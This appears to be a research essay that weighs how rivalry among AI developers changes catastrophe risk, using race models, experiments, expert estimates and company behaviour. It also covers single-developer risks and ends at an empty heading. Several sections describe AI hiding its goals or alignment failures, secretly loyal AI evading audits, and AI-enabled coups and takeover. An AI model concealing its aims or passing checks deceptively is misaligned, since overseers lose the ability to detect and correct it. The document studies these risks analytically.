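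### When danger restrains the racers

The labs in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep to it, so they can't respond when a rival slows down or pulls ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, below the firms' maximum speed of 1. There is a hazard only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and the hazard may grow as the gap widens.

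A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability advances, with α larger than β. Whether the firms race depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold just as unattractive as the actual, changing hazard does.

- **Low danger:** If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not. When both firms race, the frontier advances faster than safety by 1 − *g*, and the extra profit outweighs the danger for both of them.
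- **Intermediate danger:** Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may end up either racing or showing restraint. Both would prefer restraint, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival.
- **High danger:** Above (1 − *g*)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a small lead gains by slowing to the speed of safety even if its rival never slows down, because there is no danger until the rival catches up.

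In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm's payoff is 0.40 if both keep level with safety and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until a determined rival catches up and then starts racing again. It therefore races, even though mutual restraint would be better for both firms.

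If the unit of time is a year, a constant hazard at these boundaries means a 39 or 63 percent chance of disaster each year. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that firms expecting enormous growth would restrain themselves only if the danger were also very high. Slower-growing profits would lower both boundaries. Restraint also becomes easier if safety advances faster or the firms care more about later profits.

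High danger also does not guarantee a safe outcome. If the frontier is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean long exposure to the hazard and too much lost growth. This suggests that agreements to slow down are easier to keep if they start early. The firms in the model know how dangerous their technology is, whereas real developers might underestimate the danger and race when better-informed ones would not.

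### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so when one company speeds up, its rivals may not notice for some time. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement can race throughout the lag before its rival responds, and by then it has a lasting lead.

The lag in detecting cheating matters most when the danger is intermediate. At low danger, restraint fails with any lag, and at high danger it can survive any lag. Between the two, it survives only up to a maximum lag, which is shorter when the technology is less dangerous. In the example above, if the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the maximum is about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 per year, but only about one month at 0.6.

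Companies could therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators, perhaps from the AI testing organisation METR, in each company to track its research. In Gan's model, publishing findings slows the race by giving rivals the technology itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals need only learn how far the other firm has got, which companies might accept much more readily.

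### Whether more danger means a higher cost

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cost of competition need not rise steadily with danger. When the danger is low, the firms race, and more danger makes the race more harmful. At intermediate levels, the cost could be large or close to zero, depending on whether the firms settle into racing or restraint. When the danger is high and the firms start level with safety, restraint can bring the cost back down to almost zero.

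Other models differ on whether danger restrains the competitors. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race between states in which a catastrophe ruins both sides, whoever causes it. Because each side would suffer the same harm whether it went first or second, the harm doesn't affect its choice between the two, and more danger does not stop the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing and pausing, and a catastrophe can be worse for them than losing to the rival. For each gap in capability, pausing is a state's best response once the risk exceeds a certain level, although in one of the model's four "strategic worlds" a race is the only stable outcome. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a developer makes itself safer by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down does become safer, at least until its rival catches up.

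In Gan's two cases, the loss grows from 16 to 70 percent as the danger at full speed rises from 25 to 75 percent. This is only weak evidence of a steady rise, because he fits κ separately in each case so that the labs always race at the same speed. His figures imply that κ is only about 0.01 a month in the 25 percent case, so a year's head start improves a lab's odds by about 12 percent instead of multiplying them by 2.5.

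His formulas also cover the case where the danger changes but the prize stays fixed. The table gives the probability of catastrophe with three racing labs. The top-right and bottom-left figures are calculated from his results.

| How much the prize rewards speed | 25% danger at full speed | 75% danger at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (κ ≈ 0.01) | 25% | between 12% and 33% |
| Strongly (κ = 0.075) | about 30% | 75% |

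When the prize for arriving first is weak, tripling the danger of full speed makes the labs slow down so much that the actual risk may hardly change. If the prize is strong, they race almost regardless of the danger, so the risk rises as the danger does. Estimating the cost of competition therefore requires estimating both how much developers gain by arriving first and how dangerous a race would be.

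## Evidence for how much rivalry raises catastrophe risk

In all these models, whether a race adds five or fifty percentage points to the probability of catastrophe depends on inputs that nobody has measured. The evidence comes from a laboratory game, experts' estimates and the behaviour of AI companies in 2026. Nobody has observed the same technology being developed both with and without rivals, so each source covers only part of the comparison.

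### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 340 people play a simple online game in pairs. Each player ran a company that competed with the other player's to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe work, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved it forward one and a half.

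Unsafe work also earned more in each round. Two safe players got 1 unit each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one played safe, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of stopping at the end of each round, for an average length of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe work, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had been unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40 percent risk.

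Unsafe play was almost equally common in the 90 percent and 60 percent groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely in the 90 percent group. They had also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices, but it did not. The 10 percent group, which they added later, differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount. Their regressions and theoretical model both point to more unsafe play in that group, as one would expect, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

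The game's rules may explain why a higher maximum risk deterred so few people. If both players are safe throughout a nine-round race, each gets 9 units plus half the prize, or 59. If one player switches to unsafe work for one round while the rival stays safe, that player wins outright and collects 110.4 unless there is a setback. The risk of a setback is a ninth of the maximum, so the expected payoff is still about 103 in the 60 percent group and 99 in the 90 percent group. One unsafe round therefore raises the player's expected payoff by about 70 percent.

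Rivals often did the same. In exploratory analyses, the rival's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play. Among players in an average position who had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe one.

The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. After a round in which both players were safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one of the two full regressions. In the other, the effect was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. But in the estimates, a player who had just been unsafe was somewhat more likely to be unsafe again when ahead.

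The evidence for the rival's influence is also uncertain. The regression planned in advance allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that regression, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some apparent retaliation may be the result of two reckless people being paired by chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy the most successful strategies. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, players who are always unsafe do best. At 60 percent, the leading strategy is to start with an unsafe round and then copy the rival's last move. At 90 percent, the leading strategy starts with a safe round instead. The simulation fits the real players best when it includes a lot of random choice.

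The largest gap in this evidence is that every participant had a rival. Some participants would probably have played unsafely without one, because unsafe work earned more in every round regardless of the prize. To measure the effect of rivalry, an experiment would need a group that played alone, or one whose prize did not depend on finishing first.

In the experiment, a setback also harmed only the player who had it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm competitors and bystanders too. In Gan's model, that shared danger is one of the two reasons labs go too fast, and the experiment leaves it out. The players also knew the exact odds and decided alone, while companies argue about the odds and answer to investors, staff and regulators. The results lend some support to the assumption that people match a rival's risks even when they alone bear the danger, but provide no figure for *p*.

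### Greenblatt's plans and "AI 2040"

Experts usually estimate the risk for a given amount of time and effort rather than a given number of developers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government provides one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support, and in Plan E hardly anybody tries. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

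That 68-point difference reflects changes in effort as well as time, so it does not isolate the effect of rivalry. A developer with no competitors could still end up in Plan E if its leaders did not believe in the danger.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, develops a similar set of plans, and Greenblatt is one of its six authors. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the US and China agree to track AI chips and open almost all AI research to inspection. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Eli Lifland, another author, estimated how each plan would turn out if somebody attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his central estimates, as reported in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), with his chances of avoiding takeover converted into risks of takeover. Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI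 that could take over. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | Takeoff | Risk of AI takeover | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified US-China slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China, spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
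| C: leading lab spends part of its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His 75 percent risk estimate for Plan D matches the risk Gan assumed for three racing labs. Gan took that figure from the same group, so the match does not independently confirm the estimate.

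Time alone can't explain the differences in risk in the table. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its risk is 15 points lower. Plan B lasts at least six months longer than Plan C+, but its risk is only 5 points lower. Lifland's estimates evidently also depend heavily on what a developer does with its time. He assumes that people put 200 researcher-years into safety under Plan D and a million under Plan A, where the computing power for safety work is also 200,000 times greater.

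These plans also don't correspond exactly to a single developer and a race, and none describes a worldwide monopoly. In Plan A, many companies keep developing AI under shared limits. In the scenario's version of Plan B, the US merges its leading labs into one project under the president, but that project is fighting China at the same time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario leaves out a simpler possibility, in which the US government just takes over the AI companies.

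The authors' estimates of takeover risk differ far more for racing (Plan D) than for a careful slowdown (Plan A). They range from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project) under Plan D, but only from 19 to 30 percent under Plan A. By these figures, replacing Plan A with Plan D raises Greenblatt's estimate by 15 to 26 percentage points and Kokotajlo's by 60 to 71.

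Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree sharply about the level of risk but nearly agree about how much a leading lab could reduce it by spending its lead on safety. Greenblatt puts the risk under Plan C at roughly 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it at roughly 70 percent. Moving from Plan C to Plan D adds about 25 percentage points to Greenblatt's estimate and 20 to Kokotajlo's. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different parts of the scenario and rest on slightly different assumptions.

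Extra time also helps only up to a point. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, argues that a slowdown has to achieve its aims within a decade or two. Agreements break down. For example, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the US, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. About 1.5 percent of AI chips might escape detection, and by the project's calculations a secret programme could use them to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also let people train dangerous models on ever smaller computers. The project team has similar worries about an indefinite halt, which it thinks might well collapse into another race within about ten years.

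### What larger panels expect

"AI 2040" comes from people who work together and may share the same mistakes. Larger groups of experts give lower figures, although they answered different questions.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will have caused the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and leaves AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 percent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

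The 8-point difference is a conditional comparison, so it may not isolate the effect of racing. Progress might be rapid because companies are racing, or because powerful AI turns out to be easy to build. In the second case, a single developer would face much of the same danger. The respondents did describe a causal effect of speed, since optimists and pessimists alike wrote that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But some of the difference could also come from the chance that AI never becomes very powerful after a slow start.

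The definition of catastrophe also differs from the one used for *p*. It excludes an AI that seizes permanent control while killing few people, but includes a controllable AI that causes enough deaths in a war.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants judged 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The panel estimated a 16.6 percent chance that this risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and about a 7 percent chance if they adopted pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

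The fall of roughly 10 points reflects safeguards that would leave the competitors in place, so it can't be taken as the cost of competition. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards vague, so one expert may have pictured safety audits and another a treaty. The threshold for catastrophic harm, for example a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, is also far short of extinction. The 16.6 percent can't simply be added to the panel's 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, because a rushed release of a dangerous system could belong under either heading.

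Comparing the two surveys suggests that the Delphi figures may be high. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050. The experts also give a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 percent. The Delphi panel assigns a similar probability to harm from competitive dynamics alone, even though its threshold for deaths is much higher. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull upwards, and they also count harms such as the collapse of democracy. Differences in how researchers ask the question could easily be as large as the effect of competition.

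### Converting these judgements into a cost of competition

To use estimates like Lifland's, an analyst has to decide how likely each combination of time and effort is in each world. If $w_i$ is the probability of combination *i* in a given world and $r_i$ is the risk of catastrophe under it, then

$p = \sum_i w_i r_i$

These weights depend only partly on the number of developers. Two races with three developers each can leave very different amounts of time, because the leader may be nine months ahead in one and two weeks ahead in the other. A leader that slows down may also lose less of its lead than expected. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese developers, who would have fewer advanced models to learn from and fewer algorithms to steal.

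Effort can vary even more. A single developer has time to be careful, but its leaders may not use it if they are overconfident, impatient to collect the benefits or worried about a secret rival. "AI 2040" warns of a similar problem with Plan B, where a government might sabotage China and then not slow down at all.

The conversion below uses Lifland's risk estimates for Plans A, B, C and D. The weights for the race are based on the rounded ratio between the midpoints of the authors' odds for Plans C and D. The weights for the single developer are invented and describe a worldwide monopoly that is usually careful.

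| Time and effort | Risk | Single developer | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| About six years, enormous safety effort | 28% | 40% | 0% |
| Two to three years, mostly for safety | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Just over a year, part of it for safety | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| About a year, minimal safety effort | 75% | 20% | 70% |
| **Average risk** | | **47.2%** | **70.5%** |

For the single developer, the sum is 0.4 × 28 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 = 47.2. On these weights, rivalry adds about 23 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. An analyst who equated the single developer with Plan A and the race with Plan D would get 47 points, about twice as many, but would be assuming that one developer always uses its time well and that racing developers never do.

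The result depends heavily on how careful the single developer is. If the weights in its column are 10, 20, 20 and 50 percent, its risk rises to 62.3 percent and rivalry adds only 8 percentage points. If the developer always makes a minimal effort, its risk is 75 percent and the race is safer by 4.5 points, because some racing leaders would use part of their lead to work on safety.

The estimate also depends on which expert's figures are used. With the same race weights, the risk of catastrophe in a race is 37.5 percent on Greenblatt's 2026 figures and 84 percent on Kokotajlo's. Borrowing risks from these plans also introduces errors. For example, Plan B's 50 percent describes a project in conflict with China, so it may be too high for a monopoly with no foreign rivals. Each figure also averages over how hard AI is to align, and an estimate of the total cost has to account for each level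 of difficulty separately.

This calculation covers only the risk of takeover, which is *p* in the formula. Lifland also estimates the chance of a "great future", at 42 percent under Plan A and 10 percent under Plan D. Dividing each figure by the plan's chance of avoiding takeover gives the chance of a great future if takeover is avoided, which is 58 percent under Plan A and 40 percent under Plan D. On his estimates, a full-speed race does not make up for its takeover risk with better outcomes when takeover is avoided, at least compared with a common rule.

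### How companies behaved in 2026

Company conduct is the only evidence here about the actual competitors, but most of it fits more than one explanation. An action's weight as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if rivalry strongly affected the pace of development than if it hardly did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company leader has an 80 percent chance of publicly calling for a joint slowdown if rivalry matters a lot and a 60 percent chance if it matters little. After such a call, someone who had put the chance that rivalry matters a lot at 50 percent should raise it to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent.

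According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. Several company leaders, including Altman and Amodei, have also backed a slower pace.

If rivalry mattered little, leaders who wanted to slow down could do so, and worried employees could take their case to their own managers. Asking a government to coordinate everyone makes more sense if slowing down alone would put a company at a disadvantage. But a company that felt secure might also ask for rules, because it distrusted other companies' safety work or hoped to burden smaller competitors.

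Supporting "pacing" is also a weak commitment, because the word can cover many policies. Under IFP's proposal, companies would shift resources from the most dangerous automated research to safety work or new products once that research crossed a threshold. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. A company would give stronger evidence of restraint by accepting a specific limit that didn't apply to its rivals.

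Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model shows that competition did not force it to offer the model to everyone as soon as it could. Because the decision was an action, it is more informative than a statement. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey took it as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable, while others argued that this kind of voluntary restraint can replace government action.

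That restraint concerned release, however, and a company can keep a model from the public while using it to build the next one. If rivalry mattered little, companies that saw serious danger would probably slow their training and internal research too. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between companies' internal models and those the public can use, which would make release dates an even poorer guide to the pace of development.

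The White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, is similarly ambiguous. If rivalry had little effect on the signatories' pace, they would lose little by accepting a common limit, so the lack of one suggests that at least some of them wanted to keep the chance to get ahead. But companies that thought speed was harmless and a government that wanted faster progress would also have had no reason to include a limit.

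Amodei opposes a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. This is stronger evidence, and fairly direct testimony, that rivalry affects his company's pace, because otherwise the fear would make no difference to what he was willing to stop. However, the argument would also be useful to anyone who wanted to keep building for other reasons.

Companies' use of computing power is better evidence than their statements because it is harder to misrepresent. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that by some estimates the leading labs use about half their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting this to something like 10 percent. The current share doesn't by itself show the effect of rivalry, since a developer without rivals might use as much if it expected better AI to be very profitable.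 A better test is whether a lab cuts its research share when its nearest rival falls behind and raises it when the rival catches up. If rivalry mattered little, the share would hardly change. IFP recommends that companies publish more information about trends in automated research, and outsiders could run this test if that information included how companies divide their computing power.

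## Estimating the risks a single developer brings

In most race models, a developer without rivals takes no avoidable risk, because it knows how dangerous its AI is and has no reason to hurry. A real developer might misjudge the danger, or its leaders might use the AI to take power. Misjudging the danger raises *p*, while a lasting seizure of power lowers *V*, the average value of the futures without catastrophe.

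### A lone developer's own mistakes

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo describes how a leading project could build a dangerous AI without realising it. He guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He predicts that they will hide AGI for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Those leaders would want to believe that the safety methods worked, because they had approved them.

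Developers might also get no warning, because some alignment failures, in which an AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend, would lead the AI to hide the problem. Kokotajlo thinks a single hidden failure could be catastrophic once people trust a highly capable system with wide access and responsibility.

Government involvement might not help. The project's leaders could brief the president early and ask for help in keeping the technology from China. If an employee later reported a danger, the White House might see that person as a traitor rather than a whistleblower. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

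His essay is about a leader that still has rivals, so only part of it applies to a worldwide monopoly. A monopoly would have no competitors to alarm, though it could still fear voters and regulators. It could also publish its safety evidence, which would answer much of the criticism.

Without competitors, a single developer would lose some of its best-informed critics. Its mistakes would also spread further. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that the government and the armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a flaw in its AI could affect every system they used. If several companies had similar capabilities, one company's AI could monitor another's.

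However, a lone developer has time to stop and learn between systems, and there is only one set of secrets to guard. It can also hire outside critics, whereas a company in a race can't easily get more time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 percent of new systems have a dangerous fault. A racing company finds 60 percent of these faults before deployment, so 12 percent of its systems go into use with one. A lone developer, with more time, finds 80 percent, which leaves 6 percent. If rivals catch half of what the racing company misses, its rate also falls to 6 percent. But if the lone developer brings in auditors as good as those rivals, its rate falls to 3 percent. These are rates per system, and five racing companies would together deploy more systems than the lone developer.

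Records of past faults could show which effect is larger. If rivals often find serious faults that a company's own staff missed, and independent auditors don't, a monopoly loses scrutiny it can't easily replace. If a few more weeks of internal testing would have exposed most of the faults, extra time for testing matters more than that scrutiny. It would also help to know whether companies with longer leads wait longer after a failed safety test. If they don't, a lone developer may not use its extra time either.

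As a remedy, Kokotajlo wants developers to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally, and to publish a safety case, a document that explains why they think they are not endangering the public. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems. The same small group would still make the decisions, and hostile actors would learn some things sooner. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the second drawback, because the Chinese government would probably find out anyway.

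### Seizure by insiders

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's coup report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. A small group with such AI might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

To seize power, a single developer would need AI that obeyed it rather than the law or the public. A chief executive might get such AI openly, by replacing engineers with AI systems trained to follow instructions. The executive could then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, so that it appeared to serve its users while working for the executive. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, and eventually the armed forces might buy weapons controlled by secretly loyal AI. Checks at the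 time of purchase might come too late, because the AI could work hard to pass them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, although in 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to detect.

If the group's AI was far better at hacking than anyone else's, the group might also take over autonomous weapons that the armed forces already used, without having planted anything in military systems beforehand. This would be easier if one project's AI had designed most of those weapons, since they would probably share weaknesses. Or the group might build its own weapons in automated factories, where there would be no human workers to expose the plan. It might not need to control the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

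All of this is easier for a project without competitors. Such a project would in effect audit itself for secret loyalties, possibly using AI that was already compromised. Forethought also sees a serious risk when several companies have similar capabilities, because a chief executive or senior official could still misuse one company's AI.

### A head of government with a state project

A president or prime minister already has legal authority, so this route may not need hidden code. A president who commands the armed forces can argue that military AI should obey presidential orders. Designers in a hurry, perhaps during an international crisis, may not settle what the AI should do when those orders conflict with the law.

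Outside the military, AI could replace civil servants who might have resigned, leaked or refused orders. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers selectively against opponents. A leader with sole access to AI with superhuman skill in political strategy could also use it to help win elections and gradually weaken the courts and legislature. Forethought adds that revenue from AI projects could make governments less accountable, as often happens in countries rich in natural resources, where governments don't depend on taxing their citizens.

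A state project shortens this route because it puts the best AI inside the government from the start. But a president could buy AI from five private companies and demand that it obey. So extra developers probably offer less protection against a head of government than against a company's own leaders.

### Lawful growth into a world government

A single developer could also come to rule without a coup. By default, the people who govern an AGI project would decide how its AI behaves, including how it builds its successors. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might gain more power than the rest of the world could resist. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought suggests that the project could automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative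 but plausible. The project might then choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

Other countries could try to prevent this early on. They might threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until the project gave them its model weights. Such threats would work less well against a coalition of governments, which would have more military force, might control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer opponents outside. A coalition may therefore be more likely than a single government to end up ruling the world. But it is less likely to become a dictatorship, because its members can resist if one of them becomes authoritarian.

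Such a government would not necessarily amount to narrow control. Forethought argues that most of the gain comes from replacing one ruler with a coalition of democracies, which multiplies the number of people represented by about a hundred million. Extending representation from the coalition to the whole world multiplies that number by only about ten. This argument depends on measuring by ratios. The second step adds far more people, and without it they would have no vote with which to protect themselves. An analyst should therefore score a coalition government separately from both a dictatorship and a world democracy.

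### Why the control could last

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, a successor wants something different, or subordinates rebel. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Preserving the values is mainly a problem of storing information. Rulers could record what they wanted in great detail and keep many copies, with error correction using extra data to find and repair damage to the files. AI systems, which don't age or need to be persuaded, would carry out those wishes. If one broke down or began to behave differently, another could restore it from a stored copy. They could also watch for rebellion and defend the regime.

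An unchanging regime might still have trouble with new ideas. An intelligent system can revise its goals by thinking about them, so the rulers might have to forbid some kinds of philosophy. But new technology often raises philosophical questions, and it is not clear that a regime could suppress those questions and still make technical progress.

Robin Hanson makes a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias. He expects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years, so its rule would not last forever, though a billion years is still long enough to count as lock-in.

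The long-run cost of narrow control depends on how long it lasts. A regime with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of surviving for about 34 years. For an even chance of surviving a million years, it would need to reduce that yearly risk to about one in 1.4 million. If a regime lasts 1,000 years and the world then recovers completely, it takes up only a millionth of a billion-year future. The claim that narrow control would cause a large loss of long-run value, and not just a terrible episode, therefore depends on the lock-in argument.

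Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about what would be possible, so an analyst would still need to estimate how likely it is. The rulers would also need AI that reliably did what they wanted. If alignment is easy, there is therefore likely to be less risk of AI takeover but more opportunity for lasting human dictatorship. Treating the two risks as independent leaves out this connection.

### The chance of a seizure with one project or five

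The next example, again with invented numbers, compares one project with five. The lone project has a 20 percent chance of an attempted seizure, and an attempt has an 80 percent chance of success. The chance of a successful seizure is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent.

With five projects, each has a 10 percent chance of an attempt. The figure is lower because, as Forethought suggests, many leaders may try only if they find themselves with a clear opportunity, and rivals make that less likely. Rivals can also help to defeat an attempt, so the chance of success is only 15 percent. Each project then has a 1.5 percent chance of a successful seizure. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one success is

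$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.15)^5 = 1 - 0.985^5 \approx 0.07$

or about 7 percent. There is a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five makes an attempt, twice the figure for the lone project. The five are safer overall only because most of their attempts fail. The table shows what happens if more of them succeed.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Chance of a seizure with five projects |
|---|---|
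| 15% | 7% |
| 34% | 16% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 34% |

The two arrangements are equally dangerous when the chance of success, *s*, satisfies

$1 - (1 - 0.1s)^5 = 0.16, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{1 - 0.84^{1/5}}{0.1} \approx 0.34$

Above about 34 percent, five projects are more dangerous than one.

Coups have historically succeeded far more often than 15 percent of the time. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. At that rate, the five projects would have a 23 percent chance of a seizure, compared with 16 percent for the lone project. Anyone who thinks that five are safer therefore has to explain why rival AI developers would stop a much larger share of attempts than governments have.

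The comparison with past coups is loose, however. Powell and Thyne counted a coup as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, which is weak evidence of whether anyone could hold it for centuries. They left out plots that never became open attempts, so the success rate per plan is lower than 49.7 percent. They also excluded seizures of power by sitting leaders, the route a head of government would take. Only 12 of the attempts were in Europe. A third of those succeeded, which is very close to the break-even point, but 12 cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

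The example also assumes that every threat comes from inside one of the projects. Suppose there is a further 5 percent chance that a head of government seizes power, however many developers there are. The total risk would then be about 20 percent with one project and 12 percent with five. The gap hardly changes, but five projects look much less safe than before.

Finally, someone could seize power in one country without gaining lasting control of the world. If half of the successful seizures led to such control, the original figures of 16 and 7 percent would fall to 8 and slightly under 4 percent. The true share could be higher or lower than half, and it could differ between the two worlds, because with five projects the new ruler may still face a rival with comparable AI.

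### Oversight, divided authority and shared access

The 80 percent success rate is for a lone project with weak safeguards. If better safeguards cut that rate to 30 percent, the chance of a seizure would fall from 16 to 6 percent, just below the figure for the five projects. On this risk at least, a single project with strong safeguards could be safer than several racing projects with weak ones.

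Forethought recommends that no one be able to train, change or direct the most powerful AI alone. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review the code. Developers should record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that others can check later whether anyone has altered it. Outside auditors would need access to the model's internal workings and training data to look for secret loyalties.

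The armed forces could divide command of autonomous weapons among many officers, or require several people to approve large operations. They could also buy from several suppliers, but this would offer little protection if all the suppliers used the same project's AI to design their weapons.

Writing rules for the AI is harder. The AI should obey the law, but the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis. A committee could interpret the rules, but if every AI system always deferred to it, its members could stage a coup themselves. Forethought does not claim to have solved this, and recommends testing the rules on a huge range of cases, including absurd ones.

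Sharing access also reduces the risk, but how widely to share depends on the capability. Forethought would generally share AI for strategy and analysis with the public. It would initially give hacking tools only to the people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies supervise weapons research. A centralised project should answer to legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments.

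If the project is international, shared ownership gives other governments a say. Forethought suggests an agreement that expires after some years, so that members have to renegotiate when they know more. The agreement would fix each country's share of the votes, because otherwise a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed shares may become very unrepresentative as populations change. The project's promises to outsiders would give them less reason to steal its technology or attack the project.

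A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar still think that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. A government can't change a supplier's contract on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Safeguards may also prevent the clear opportunity that tempts a leader. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has tested such safeguards against a leader with superhuman AI, so the fall from 80 to 30 percent is only an illustration.

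### When the race has a winner

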